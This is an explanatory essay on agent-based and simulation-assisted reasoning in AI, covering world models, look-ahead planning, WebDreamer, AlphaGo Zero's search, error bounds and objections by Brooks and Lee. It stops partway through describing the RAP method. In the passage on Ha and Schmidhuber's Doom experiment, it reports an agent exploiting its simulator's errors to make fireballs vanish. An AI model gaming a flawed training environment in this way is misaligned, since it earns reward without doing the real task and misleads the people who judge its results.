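# Agent-based and simulation-assisted reasoning in AI: the case for a capability leap and the evidence so far

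## What agent-based and simulation-assisted reasoning mean

Agent-based reasoning and simulation-assisted reasoning are two ways to get more out of an AI model than by having it simply answer a question. In agent-based reasoning, a system works on a problem by taking a step in some environment, such as a web browser or a computer's file system, receiving the result, and then taking the next step. In simulation-assisted reasoning, a system predicts the results of its possible actions before choosing one. The two are often used together because an agent has many actions to choose from, and some could have serious consequences if they are wrong. Related proposals divide a single problem among several copies of a model.

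Some researchers expect these methods to bring the next large gain in AI capability. They are right only if simulation improves results, does so more than spending the same computation on ordinary reasoning, and produces a gain large enough to count as a leap. A method could easily improve a weak agent and still perform worse than a model that reasons for longer.

### From chatbot to agent

A language model is a neural network that continues text. A chatbot, in the narrow sense, is a language model that answers messages and does nothing in the world between receiving a message and answering it.

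Developers have since added the chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model may write before its answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. The model may also have tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the tool that the model's output calls for, adds the result to the model's input, and supplies memory and instructions. The harness can repeat this cycle until the task is done. *R-WoM* (2025) describes the usual loop for agents that operate a computer, in which the model receives an observation, writes a thought, outputs an action, and then receives the next observation.

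Leading chatbots of late 2026 combine the chain of thought, the tools and the loop. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination as the dominant approach and lists web browsing, software engineering and deep research among its uses. Any further step has to improve on this combination, because beating a model that answers in one attempt without tools would now prove very little.

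*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes many of these agents as "largely reactive". An agent may patch a file without simulating how the change will affect the running program, or pick a link without any model of how the site will respond over the next few clicks.

### A trip with one irreversible step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to get her to a hotel in a small town on Friday as cheaply as possible. Flight A costs €90, lands at 23:40 and is non-refundable. Flight B costs €150 and lands at 17:00. A train from the airport to the town costs €10, and a taxi costs €140. The last train leaves at midnight.

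The state is everything that matters to the task, which in this example is the money left, the tickets in hand and the timetable. An agent rarely has access to all of it. It receives observations, such as the page that lists the flights, and works from an estimate of the rest, which Deng and colleagues call a belief state. An action is anything the agent can do next, from opening a page to pressing the button that pays. A policy is the rule that picks an action in a given state. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (around 1990), describes it as the function formed by the system's current set of reactions. The value of a state is how well things should go from there on, measured here as minus the rest of the bill. A world model W takes a state and a proposed action and predicts the next state: s<sub>t+1</sub> = W(s<sub>t</sub>,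 a<sub>t</sub>).

A reactive policy maps observations directly to actions. Suppose its rule amounts to booking the cheapest flight that arrives on Friday. It books A, the traveller misses the train, and the taxi brings the total to €230. Acting well after the booking can't fix this, because discarding the ticket for A and buying B would cost €250 in total.

A rollout is one imagined sequence of actions and predicted states, and look-ahead means comparing rollouts before acting. In one rollout, the agent books flight A, lands at 23:40, misses the train and takes a taxi, for a total of €230. In another, it books flight B, lands at 17:00 and takes the train, for a total of €160. The agent compares the totals and books flight B.

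Predictions are usually uncertain, so suppose that the traveller who takes flight A catches the midnight train with probability p. The expected cost of A is then 100p + 230(1 − p), or 230 − 130p, which falls below €160 only if p is above about 54 percent. A world model that puts p at 30 percent gives an expected cost of €191, and the agent books B. If the true figure is 30 percent but the world model puts it at 90, the estimate for A drops to €113 and the same procedure books the wrong flight. (The general planning formula does this sum over longer sequences and adds a value for the state where each rollout stops.)

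The example favors look-ahead, since a good chatbot of late 2026 would probably not follow so crude a rule. It might well note in its chain of thought that 23:40 is tight for a midnight train, which is already a small rollout in prose. It could also look up how often that flight lands late before paying. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) calls such information-gathering steps epistemic actions and treats them separately from foresight. It gives the example of a car about to change lanes, where a simulator may sample futures in which the blind spot happens to be empty, although the decision requires checking the blind spot. And if A came with free cancellation for a day, the agent could book it, investigate, and cancel if necessary. Simulation matters most where a mistake would be serious and neither a search nor an easily reversed trial would reveal it in time.

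Deng and colleagues distinguish simulation from ordinary reasoning about the future by its format. A simulative plan states the current belief, a proposed action, the predicted next state, the next action, and so on, so that the agent can later check each prediction against events. They argue that ordinary chain of thought lacks these ingredients. That seems too strong, since they made the training data for their main system by having a language model reconstruct such plans from the ordinary reasoning traces of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and those traces must have contained the raw material. The difference is better described as one of explicitness, so a gain credited to simulation may partly come from writing the plan down more clearly.

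The closest working counterpart to the trip example is WebDreamer, a web agent described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). Gu, Zhang and colleagues built it because many actions on the web, such as submitting an order or creating an account, cannot be undone. At each step, a language model proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a model writes a short description of how the page would change, and can then extend the simulation with a further action. A language model grades each simulated sequence 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track, and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages the grades, executes the action with the highest average, reads the real page that results, and starts over. Control engineers call this re-planning after every real step "model predictive control".

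With five candidate actions, three steps of look-ahead and four rollouts for each candidate, the agent makes 60 predictions before a single click. A fair test is therefore an equal-compute comparison, which lets the rival method use as much compute, for instance on a longer chain of thought.

An agent can save computation by simulating only when it seems worthwhile. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), the agent marks each action for either the real environment or the world model. Simulating an action adds a hypothetical observation to the agent's history without changing the real state. Deng and colleagues train a "configurator" that decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue an old one or act directly.

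### Three meanings of "agent-based"

"Agent-based and simulation-assisted reasoning" can mean one agent acting in a loop, several model instances working together, or a simulated population. Research on all three goes by similar names, but evidence about one does not apply to the others.

The agent that books the trip is a single agent in a loop. It observes, acts and observes again, with or without any look-ahead.

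In a multi-agent system, several model instances divide, check or debate the work on one task. One instance might search for flights while another reads the rail timetable and a third looks for mistakes in the itinerary. Any gain may come from the division of labour, the checking, or just the extra computation used by three instances. The distinction between multi-agent and single-agent systems isn't sharp. The first version of Deng and colleagues' system used separately prompted models to decide whether to plan and to produce the plan, but viewed from outside, the system acts as one agent.

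Agent-based modelling is older than language models and has a different purpose. A researcher writes down how individual actors behave, lets many of them interact, and observes what the population does. An airline might simulate ten thousand travellers, each with a budget and a deadline, to find out which flights fill up when the fare for A rises. The simulation does not solve the traveller's problem, although its output could inform someone who is trying to. Researchers have recently begun to use language models as the actors. A model that imitates one user's replies, which Li and colleagues count as a kind of world model, is similar but has no interacting population.

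### Where the simulation comes from

A language model's own text is the easiest simulator to obtain. Li and colleagues define a text world model as one that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state, such as a web page, a program's output or a person's reply. For the trip, it might write that the site charges the card, issues a non-refundable ticket and shows a confirmation page. The designer can have it predict the whole next state or only the change. Predicting the change usually works better on the web, because a page may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) while a click alters only a few elements. This approach avoids having to program the environment's rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is right. *TESS* (2026), on planning for household agents, rejects this kind of simulator because each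 call uses computation and may return a hallucination (fluent but false text).

An external simulator avoids that problem. It may be a physics engine, which uses equations to compute how objects move, or a working copy of the environment. Gu and colleagues compare WebDreamer with an agent that searches by clicking through self-hosted copies of websites. To return to an earlier page, the agent resets the copy and repeats the clicks that led there. The results are exact for whatever the copy includes. But a traveller's agent cannot reset an airline's live booking system, and a copy of the airline's site would not include the railway.

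The agent can also write the simulator as a program. In *TESS*, the state is a graph of objects and the relations between them, and a language model writes one Python function for each type of action, because opening a fridge and opening a cabinet have much the same effect. A precondition function checks whether the action is possible in the current state, and the main function then edits the graph to give the predicted next state. Classical planning software has long described actions in this way. A booking function for the trip would check that the money left covers the fare, subtract the fare, and add a ticket with the refund flag set to "no". Such code gives the same answer every time and a person can read it, but it omits anything its author didn't include, so if no function accounts for the last train, every rollout of flight A looks cheap.

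The remaining source is a neural network that learns to predict video or a compressed version of it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a simple one in *World Models*, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still uses it as its teaching example. One network compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers (32 for a car-racing game), called the latent state. A second network takes the latent state and the agent's action and outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state. A model that predicts latent states is called a latent world model. When its predictions are fed back in as input, it produces an imagined game. This kind of model suits driving and robotics, where words poorly describe what the camera shows, but it would help little with choosing between two air fares.

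### Simulation before a decision and simulation in training

An agent can use any of these simulators when it makes a decision, as in the trip example, or learn from them beforehand. For example, a developer might build an imitation travel site and have an agent make ten thousand practice bookings, with a reward for cheap arrivals. The finished agent may then pick flight B without simulating anything, because late landings went badly during training. In the standard terms, which *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* uses, control is model-free if the trained policy no longer consults the world model when it acts, and model-based if it does. Gains from practice in simulation are real, but they are not evidence for look-ahead.

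In an early demonstration of imagined practice, Sutton had an agent learn to find its way through a maze on a six-by-nine grid while also learning a model of the maze. For every real step, the agent took hypothetical steps in that world model, and it updated its policy from both. Without hypothetical steps, each trip to the goal taught the agent about only one more square of the route. With a hundred for each real step, it was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. Sutton called this planning, although the agent just follows its policy when it moves.

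The racing agent of Ha and Schmidhuber is an in-between case because it used a predictive network but never simulated future steps before acting. Its controller, the part that steers, has only 867 adjustable numbers. With only a compressed view of the current frame, it scored an average of 632 over 100 tracks. When it also received the predictive network's internal state, it scored 906, enough to count as solving the game. Information about what comes next therefore helped the agent even though it still only reacted, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to a racing driver acting on instinct.

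They then trained a second agent entirely inside the imagined version of another game, based on the shooter Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the imagined game is. At a low temperature of 0.1, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than the 210 achieved by moving at random. The imagined monsters had stopped shooting, so the agent learned nothing useful. In other runs, the agent found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder and the agent survived for 918 steps there, but it reached 1,092 in the real game, above the 750 needed to count as solving it. Scores varied a great deal from run to run, and only tests in the real game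 showed which temperature worked. Any agent that optimises against an imperfect simulator, including one that plans a trip, faces the same hazard, because an option may rank first only as a result of an error in its predicted outcome.

### An old idea and an old objection

The idea is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Early AI programs used models written by hand. SHRDLU, in the late 1960s, could answer questions about a small world of blocks, but nobody managed to extend such models to realistic settings. Around 1990 researchers turned to models that a system learns for itself. One example was Sutton's maze. Another was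 Schmidhuber's system in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, which joined two recurrent neural networks (networks that carry information forward from one moment to the next). One network modelled the environment and the other controlled the actions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always exactly up to date and contains every detail. A robot therefore needs to sense it appropriately and often enough. He also objected to general-purpose descriptions, since the right description depends on the task. For example, a list of where the bananas are doesn't help in deciding whether they are rotten. He supported his argument with robots such as Tom and Jerry, toy cars with four one-bit sensors whose entire program fitted on a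 chip of 256 logic gates. They wandered about, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects without running into them.

Sutton's own experiments support Brooks's concern about stale models. When Sutton blocked the short path through a maze after 1,000 steps, one of his systems earned almost no reward from then on, and two others needed about 800 steps to find another route. Today's reactive agents in a sense follow Brooks's approach, because they reread the current page instead of relying on a prediction of it. But while a toy car that steers slightly wrong can correct itself a fraction of a second later, an agent that has paid for flight A can't recover the fare by checking the page again.

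Deep learning revived the idea, notably in Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing agents, and language models then gave it a new form. Gu and colleagues reasoned that training on web-scale data should already enable a language model to predict what a click on a website will do. Work on text world models has grown rapidly since 2025, according to a count by Li and colleagues, and several large AI companies are now building their own world models.

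Researchers disagree about whether language models contain a coherent model of anything. In 2025 Quanta Magazine reported that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, thought it obvious that they do. The magazine concluded, however, that the evidence pointed to "bags of heuristics", large collections of disconnected rules of thumb. Its main example was a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT had trained to give directions in Manhattan. The directions were nearly perfect, but performance collapsed when the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets at random. Models have advanced since, and one trained only on routes is a narrow case. Still, look-ahead requires an agent to predict the results of actions it has not yet tried, and disconnected rules of thumb are likely to be least reliable for those predictions.

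## The theoretical argument for a large gain, and its limits

Under strict conditions, looking ahead to predict the result of each option provably can't make an agent's choices worse and may improve them, because the agent can still pick the option it would have chosen anyway. The game of Go meets those conditions, and look-ahead produced an enormous gain there, but most tasks that people would give to an agent meet them only in part.

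### The planning formula

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, set out the general rule for planning with a world model. In slightly shortened notation, the agent chooses the actions a<sub>t</sub>, …, a<sub>T−1</sub> that maximise

E( γ<sub>t</sub>r(s<sub>t</sub>) + … + γ<sub>T−1</sub>r(s<sub>T−1</sub>) + γ<sub>T</sub>V(s<sub>T</sub>) ).

The actions form a candidate plan that runs from the present, t, to a horizon, T. The reward r(s<sub>k</sub>) measures how well the state at step k serves the agent's goal. The discount γ<sub>k</sub> shrinks with time, so early rewards count for more than late ones. The final value V(s<sub>T</sub>) estimates how much everything after the horizon is worth. E is the expected value. A world model may predict several possible next states for one action, so the formula weights each path by its probability, the product of the probabilities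 of its steps.

In the trip example, the rewards are the payments with a minus sign. If the rollouts run all the way to the hotel, V is zero because nothing remains to be paid. If they stop when the plane lands, V has to account for the remaining payments. These are €10 for flight B. For flight A, with a 30 percent chance of catching the train, the expected amount is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 140, or €101, which again gives a total of €191. An agent whose V ignored the journey from the airport would book flight A, however well it predicted the flight itself.

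Xing and colleagues first write the rule using the true state of the world and its true response to each action. An agent can use this version only in simple cases such as Go and chess. Their version for ordinary agents uses the agent's belief state and its world model's predictions instead. The two formulas look almost identical, but how well the second works depends on how accurate the belief state and predictions are.

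Both versions also simplify by taking the maximum over whole sequences of actions, so a plan can't branch on what the agent learns along the way. A traveller with a cancellable ticket would want a plan like "book A, then switch if the forecast is bad". Replanning after every real step recovers some of this flexibility, but an agent that scores only fixed sequences will still undervalue options that let it wait and see.

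The formula also gives a reason to expect a large gain. The rules of a domain are often compact, but they can produce more situations than any training set could cover. An agent with a good model of single steps can chain them into sequences that nobody has tried. Xing and colleagues add that such knowledge should transfer between domains, because different settings share many mechanisms. For example, they suggest that a scuba diver already knows something useful about walking on the moon.

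### What exact prediction guarantees, and what errors cost

An agent can start from any baseline policy. In each state, it simulates every available action, assuming it will follow the baseline afterwards, and picks the action with the highest expected total. The baseline's own choice is among the candidates, so the best total can't be lower than the baseline's. The same reasoning applies in every later state, so later choices don't cancel an earlier gain. Textbooks call this result the policy improvement theorem. For example, if the baseline books flight A, exact look-ahead switches to B and saves €31 on average, and if the baseline already books B, look-ahead keeps it.

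Besides exact predictions of the next state, the agent needs the exact value of the state where each rollout stops, and the time spent simulating must carry no penalty. The theorem also sets no minimum gain. A baseline that already acts perfectly gains nothing from look-ahead, so the theorem alone is no reason to expect a leap.

Now suppose the transitions are exact but each value estimate may be off by up to ε. In the trip example, with ε at €20, flight A could look as cheap as €171 and flight B as expensive as €180. The agent would then book A and lose €31, the true difference between the two. In general, the agent can lose at most 2ε on a single choice, because it may underrate the best option by up to ε and overrate another by up to ε.

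Over a long series of decisions these losses add up. With a discount factor of γ per step, an agent that looks one step ahead loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best possible policy. An agent that looks n steps ahead and plans again after each real step loses at most 2γ<sup>n</sup>ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the bound falls from 18ε for one step to about 7ε for ten. This is the classical argument for looking further ahead, since a longer rollout relies less on an inaccurate estimate of the final value.

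Errors in the world model work in the opposite direction. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the maximum total is 10. At every step, the world model puts up to 5 percent of the probability on the wrong next states. Each step can then add an error of up to 5 percent of a future worth 10, or 0.45 after discounting. Over the roughly ten steps that matter at this discount, the error in a plan's value can reach 4.5. The agent may overrate its chosen plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so it can lose up to 9 of the possible 10. An error rate of 1 percent still permits a loss of 1.8. These are worst cases, and typical losses should be far smaller, but they show that a fairly accurate world model does not by itself guarantee a small loss.

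Deng and colleagues make the stronger claim that adding a "reasonably accurate" world model to any baseline policy gives a combined policy that is no worse, and strictly better whenever simulation finds an improvement. For the proof, they cite a manuscript in preparation, *Critiques of agents*. Its likely successor is *Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, June 2026). That paper's abstract describes a survey of current agents and a proposed architecture but mentions no such theorem, so it is unconfirmed whether the proof has been published.

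Some version of the claim is provable. If each of the agent's estimates is off by at most a known amount ε, the agent can adopt the rule of departing from the baseline only when the predicted gain exceeds 2ε. Every departure is then a real improvement, so the combined policy can't be worse than the baseline. But the rule also rejects some real improvements. With ε at €20, the agent would need a predicted saving of more than €40 before it gave up flight A, so it could pass up the €31 saving that look-ahead had correctly found. The agent also needs a reliable bound on its simulator's error, which is hard to get when the simulator is a language model predicting an unfamiliar website. The claim therefore depends largely on what "reasonably accurate" means.

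### AlphaGo Zero

The best precedent for a large gain is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, which serves as a policy, and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win.

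The program improves on the network's first impression with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree in which each branch is a move and each node is the position that results. For every move, it records how often the search has tried it (N), the average value of the positions that followed (Q), and the probability that the network gave it at the outset (P). One pass of the search has four steps:

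1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each node it selects the move with the highest Q plus a bonus, which is proportional to P × √(total visits to the node) / (1 + N).
2. When it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated, it adds that position to the tree.
3. The network evaluates the new position once, which gives a value and a set of probabilities for the next moves.
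4. The program passes the value back up the path, reversing its sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other, and updates N and Q for every move along the way.

The bonus keeps the search from settling on one move too early. Suppose one move has P = 0.8, 15 visits and an average value (Q) of 0.1, while another has P = 0.2, one visit and an average value of 0.3. With 16 visits in total and the constant in front of the bonus set to 1, the first scores 0.1 + 0.2 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.4, so the next pass explores the second. The search keeps returning to that move if its values stay good, and shifts to other moves if its Q falls. After its allotted passes (1,600 per move during training), the program chooses a move according to the visit counts, and in a match it plays the one with the most visits.

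AlphaGo Zero also used this search in training, when it played against itself. The network learned to match the search's visit counts and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network then made later searches stronger. The final version learned from 29 million self-play games over about 40 days.

Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With search, and five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The same network playing its preferred move without search reached 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee Sedol, a world-class professional, in 2016 was rated 3,739. Search therefore raised the network from slightly below the Fan Hui version to far above the Lee Sedol version. By the standard formula,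 a gap of 2,130 points means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search, though this extrapolation is too extreme to take literally.

This is very strong evidence that simulation can produce a leap in capability. It is weaker evidence that simulation beats other uses of the same computation. The program with search evaluated thousands of positions per move, while the network without search evaluated one, and a Go network in 2017 could not use the extra computation for a chain of thought instead. The network without search had also learned from moves that search chose, so the comparison measures the benefit of look-ahead during play but not what simulation contributed in training.

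Go meets almost all of the theory's conditions. The rules are short and exact, so a simulator is easy to write and never wrong. Both players see the whole board, so there is no hidden state to estimate. The winner is clear at the end, so nobody has to design a measure of success. An opponent's replies are normally hard to predict, but a program can use its own judgement to choose them, assuming that each side plays for its own best outcome. It can also abandon an imagined game and start another without consequence. In the trip example, by contrast, the agent knows neither the airline's record of delays nor how the traveller would weigh €70 against a late night, and it can make a non-refundable booking only once.

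### Compounding errors and branching

Without an exact simulator, rollouts become less reliable as they get longer. Suppose that a world model predicts each next state correctly with probability 0.95, that errors are independent, and that one error spoils the rollout. The chance that the whole rollout is right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, after 10 steps and about 0.36 after 20. If the accuracy per step rises to 0.99, the chance after 20 steps is about 0.82. A rollout is more likely right than wrong for up to 13 steps at 0.95 and up to 68 steps at 0.99. A small improvement in the simulator therefore lets it look much further ahead, which is one reason to expect that look-ahead could go from useless to useful rather suddenly as models improve.

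The number of plans grows even faster. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans. The table shows the effect of a longer horizon. The loss bound in the second column assumes exact transitions and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Steps ahead | Largest loss from value errors of ε | Rollout correct at 0.95 per step | Rollout correct at 0.99 per step | Sequences with ten actions per step |
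|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18ε | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 5 | 11.8ε | 0.77 | 0.95 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 7.0ε | 0.60 | 0.90 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 2.4ε | 0.36 | 0.82 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

A designer has to compromise on rollout length. Shorter rollouts rely more on the value estimate, while each added step increases reliance on the world model, the chance of error, and the computation the search requires.

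These percentages rest on crude assumptions. Many errors are harmless, such as a wrong guess about which advertisement will appear on the next page. A simulator that underestimates every taxi fare by the same amount may still rank the options correctly, and an agent that carries out only the first action before looking again never relies directly on the twentieth predicted step. But errors can also do more damage than independent ones would, because each prediction starts from the state predicted before it. If that state omits the fact that a ticket is non-refundable, every later step that depends on a refund will be wrong too.

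The more options an agent searches, the more its simulator also tends to underestimate the cost of the one it picks. Suppose that all the options really cost the same, that the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €20, and that the agent picks whichever option looks cheapest. With ten options, the winner will look about €31 cheaper than it is, on average. With 100,000 options, it will look about €88 cheaper. The search favors options whose costs the simulator underestimates, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent learned to exploit its simulator's errors in training. AlphaGo Zero could search widely without errors about the rules because it was given the exact rules of Go, although its value estimates were imperfect.

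Exhaustive search is impractical. Even when sequences with the same opening actions share predictions, covering ten actions over five steps takes 111,110 predictions. At one second each, a single decision would take almost 31 hours. In Go, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position, there are nearly a trillion sequences of five moves. AlphaGo Zero avoided exhaustive search because its policy quickly ruled out most moves and its value estimate removed the need to play each game to the end.

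A language-model agent has to narrow its search in the same way, by simulating only a few actions that the model proposes. The quality of those proposals limits the result. If the model never proposes checking the railway timetable, the agent won't find that option by simulating five flights in detail. Look-ahead helps most when the model can propose a good option but wouldn't have ranked it first.

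### Whether a model can learn from its own simulations

One objection applies even to a perfect search. When a language model acts as its own simulator, its predictions depend only on its training, its input and some random numbers, so they can't contain more information about the world than those sources do. On this view, simulation only uses computation to restate information the model already has.

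The philosopher Sara Aronowitz and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo accept the premise but reject the conclusion. In *Learning through Simulation*, they argue that a mental simulation yields new information only in the limited sense that it changes which mental processes can use the information. They discuss a puzzle about two glasses of equal height, one wide and one thin, filled with water to the same level. People have to say which glass spills first if both are tipped at the same rate. They often get this wrong, but when they close their eyes and imagine tilting the glasses in their hands, they often answer correctly that the wide one spills first. The answer depended on knowledge in their motor system that they couldn't put into words until they ran the simulation.

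Their example from physics involves no imagery. Experiments in Munich in 2001 had seemed to fit a theory called the Bose-Hubbard model, and experiments in Zurich in 2004 had seemed to conflict with it. Another group then simulated the theory's predictions on a computer and found that the Zurich results matched them. The physicists already had the theory and the data, but they had been unable to work out what the theory implied for the experiment.

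The objection that simulation adds no new facts is too broad, because it would also rule out any benefit from doing long multiplication on paper, where the answer already follows from the two numbers. AlphaGo Zero's search added no facts about Go either, since the rules determine the value of every position, but it made the program much stronger.

But the objection is right that internal simulation can't supply new evidence about the world. Aronowitz and Lombrozo give the example of a golfer who imagines a swing. The imagined ball lands where the golfer's current motor model predicts, so if that model is biased to the left, every imagined shot will be too. Only a real swing can expose the bias. Likewise, an agent can't learn how often flight A lands late by simulating it a thousand times if nothing in its training or input bears on the question. It will only recover its initial guess more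 precisely.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo conclude that simulation is indispensable to a thinker under two conditions: real experiments are costly or risky, and the thinker can't directly inspect what its own internal models imply. An agent about to make an irreversible booking meets the first. A language model plausibly meets the second, since it can't read off the consequences of everything stored in its weights. It is less clear that the model needs simulation rather than some other kind of reasoning. Aronowitz and Lombrozo separate simulation from inference partly because a person's motor system and verbal reasoning work in different formats. A language model uses the same network and the same medium whether it simulates ("the next page will ask for a passport number") or infers ("airlines require passport details, so I should have them ready"). Their argument is a good reason to let a model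 think before it acts, but it doesn't clearly favor simulation over an equally long chain of thought. A physics engine is different because its equations and computation come from outside the language model.

### Lee's objection about real-world data

The journalist Timothy B. Lee criticizes the analogy with games in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. A program that wins at Go in a computer has won the real game, but one that succeeds in a simulated car has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving a real car. Making the simulated problem match the real one requires real-world data, which for many important tasks are slow to collect or don't exist.

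Lee's main evidence is Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. By 2021 it had reported 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, the latter about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. He attributes this trouble to the limits of simulation. To simulate an officer directing traffic, a developer has to simulate what the officer will decide, which is much harder than simulating how a car brakes. Waymo's service has since grown, so the evidence about these weaknesses is dated. There is also no control, so nobody knows how the cars would have driven without the simulated miles.

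His other two examples depend less on the state of the technology. A government planning an invasion of Taiwan would need to know the island's troop positions, its secret weapons and the morale on both sides. It can't deduce these from first principles, and it can't stage practice invasions to find out. Engineers designing a rocket know the physics but not always which details matter. They have sometimes overlooked how fuel sloshes in a tank, and if they overlook it in the design, they are likely to leave it out of the simulator too. If they understand the sloshing well enough to simulate the failure, they may already be able to prevent it.

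A reader who had taken the other side agreed, in the comments at Understanding AI, that even a superintelligence would need external data, but he expected it to build more accurate and efficient simulations from those data than human engineers can. The remaining dispute is about how much can be learned from a given amount of evidence, and neither side offers a measurement.

Lee doubts that practice in simulated worlds will carry AI far beyond human ability, but most work on look-ahead does not require so strong a claim. For example, an agent that uses simulation to choose between two flights only needs to rank them correctly. Lee also grants that simulation works where it captures enough of the task, as when OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation and the hand then solved a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. Language models complicate his argument because their training data already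 include many descriptions of how websites, programs and people respond, so some of the expensive data collection has in effect already happened for common situations.

His objection is still a good guide to where gains should appear. In software, an agent can run the actual program in a copy of its environment, which is close to what is possible in Go. In a negotiation, the outcome depends on what the other party privately wants. More computation won't reveal that, and an agent that makes up an answer in its rollouts may become overconfident. Look-ahead should therefore produce larger gains in games and code than in business or politics.

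### The theorem that capable agents already contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, any sufficiently general agent must have an internal model of its environment. Brooks had held that an agent could do without one by consulting the world itself. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent observes it fully, and that every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

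The agent's behaviour then reveals the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An algorithm can recover these probabilities by offering the agent pairs of alternative goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, an agent that must attempt the tight railway connection many times could be asked to catch the train either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it switches goals shows the probability it assigns to making the connection. The algorithm uses only the agent's choices and needs no access to its internals.

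For a connection that succeeds 30 percent of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 22 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, about 10 points at depth 51, and about 3 at depth 501. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small misjudgements would otherwise ruin them. The guarantee is weak for rare events, where even a small absolute error may be many times the true probability. An agent can therefore do well overall without having learned about a rare and possibly disastrous transition.

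A companion theorem covers agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its behaviour reveals nothing useful about the environment's probabilities. The need for a world model comes from pursuing goals over several steps.

The theorem that Richens and colleagues prove supports the view that general agents have to learn how their environment responds. But it concerns the information in a policy and leaves open how the agent uses that information. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. The result therefore doesn't show that capable agents run rollouts, or that designers should make them do so.

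The theorem may even count against adding an explicit world model. If a highly capable agent's policy already encodes accurate transition probabilities, a separate model trained on the same experience adds little information. Any remaining benefit would have to come from making that knowledge easier to use, as in the puzzle of the two glasses. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent that fails at long goals has a good world model, so adding one could supply knowledge it lacks.

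Applying the theorem to today's language-model agents takes some caution, because they see only part of their environment and websites change without notice. Still, it suggests a testable pattern in which a simulator built from knowledge the agent already has should help weak agents most, and should help less as the underlying models get better at long tasks. A simulator that provides something the agent lacks, such as exact physics or a working copy of the program it is about to change, could remain useful for much longer.

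## Experiments that prompt a language model to simulate outcomes before acting

The easiest way to try look-ahead is to skip further training of the model that chooses actions and use separate language model calls to propose actions, predict their results and score the predictions, as WebDreamer does. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers tested this approach on puzzles, arithmetic and websites. The same model usually did better with look-ahead than without it, but look-ahead used far more computation, and the models tested are now several generations old.

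### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and complete example called Reasoning via Planning, or RAP. A single model, Meta's LLaMA-33B, serves as policy and world model and supplies part of the score, with a different prompt for each role.

The main test was Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a program must rearrange colored blocks into given stacks. A state is a written description of where each block is. An action is one of four verbs (pick up, put down, stack, unstack) applied to particular blocks. The puzzle's rules determine which actions are legal, and the language model predicts what each action changes. The reward has two parts. One is the log probability that the model assigns to the action when its prompt includes some solved examples. The other grows with the number of goal conditions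 that the predicted state meets, and becomes very large when the state meets all of them.

RAP searches with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo Zero did, but with a simpler bonus for neglected moves. At each state s it follows the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + w√( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ),

where Q and N are again the value estimate and the visit counts, and w sets how much the search explores.

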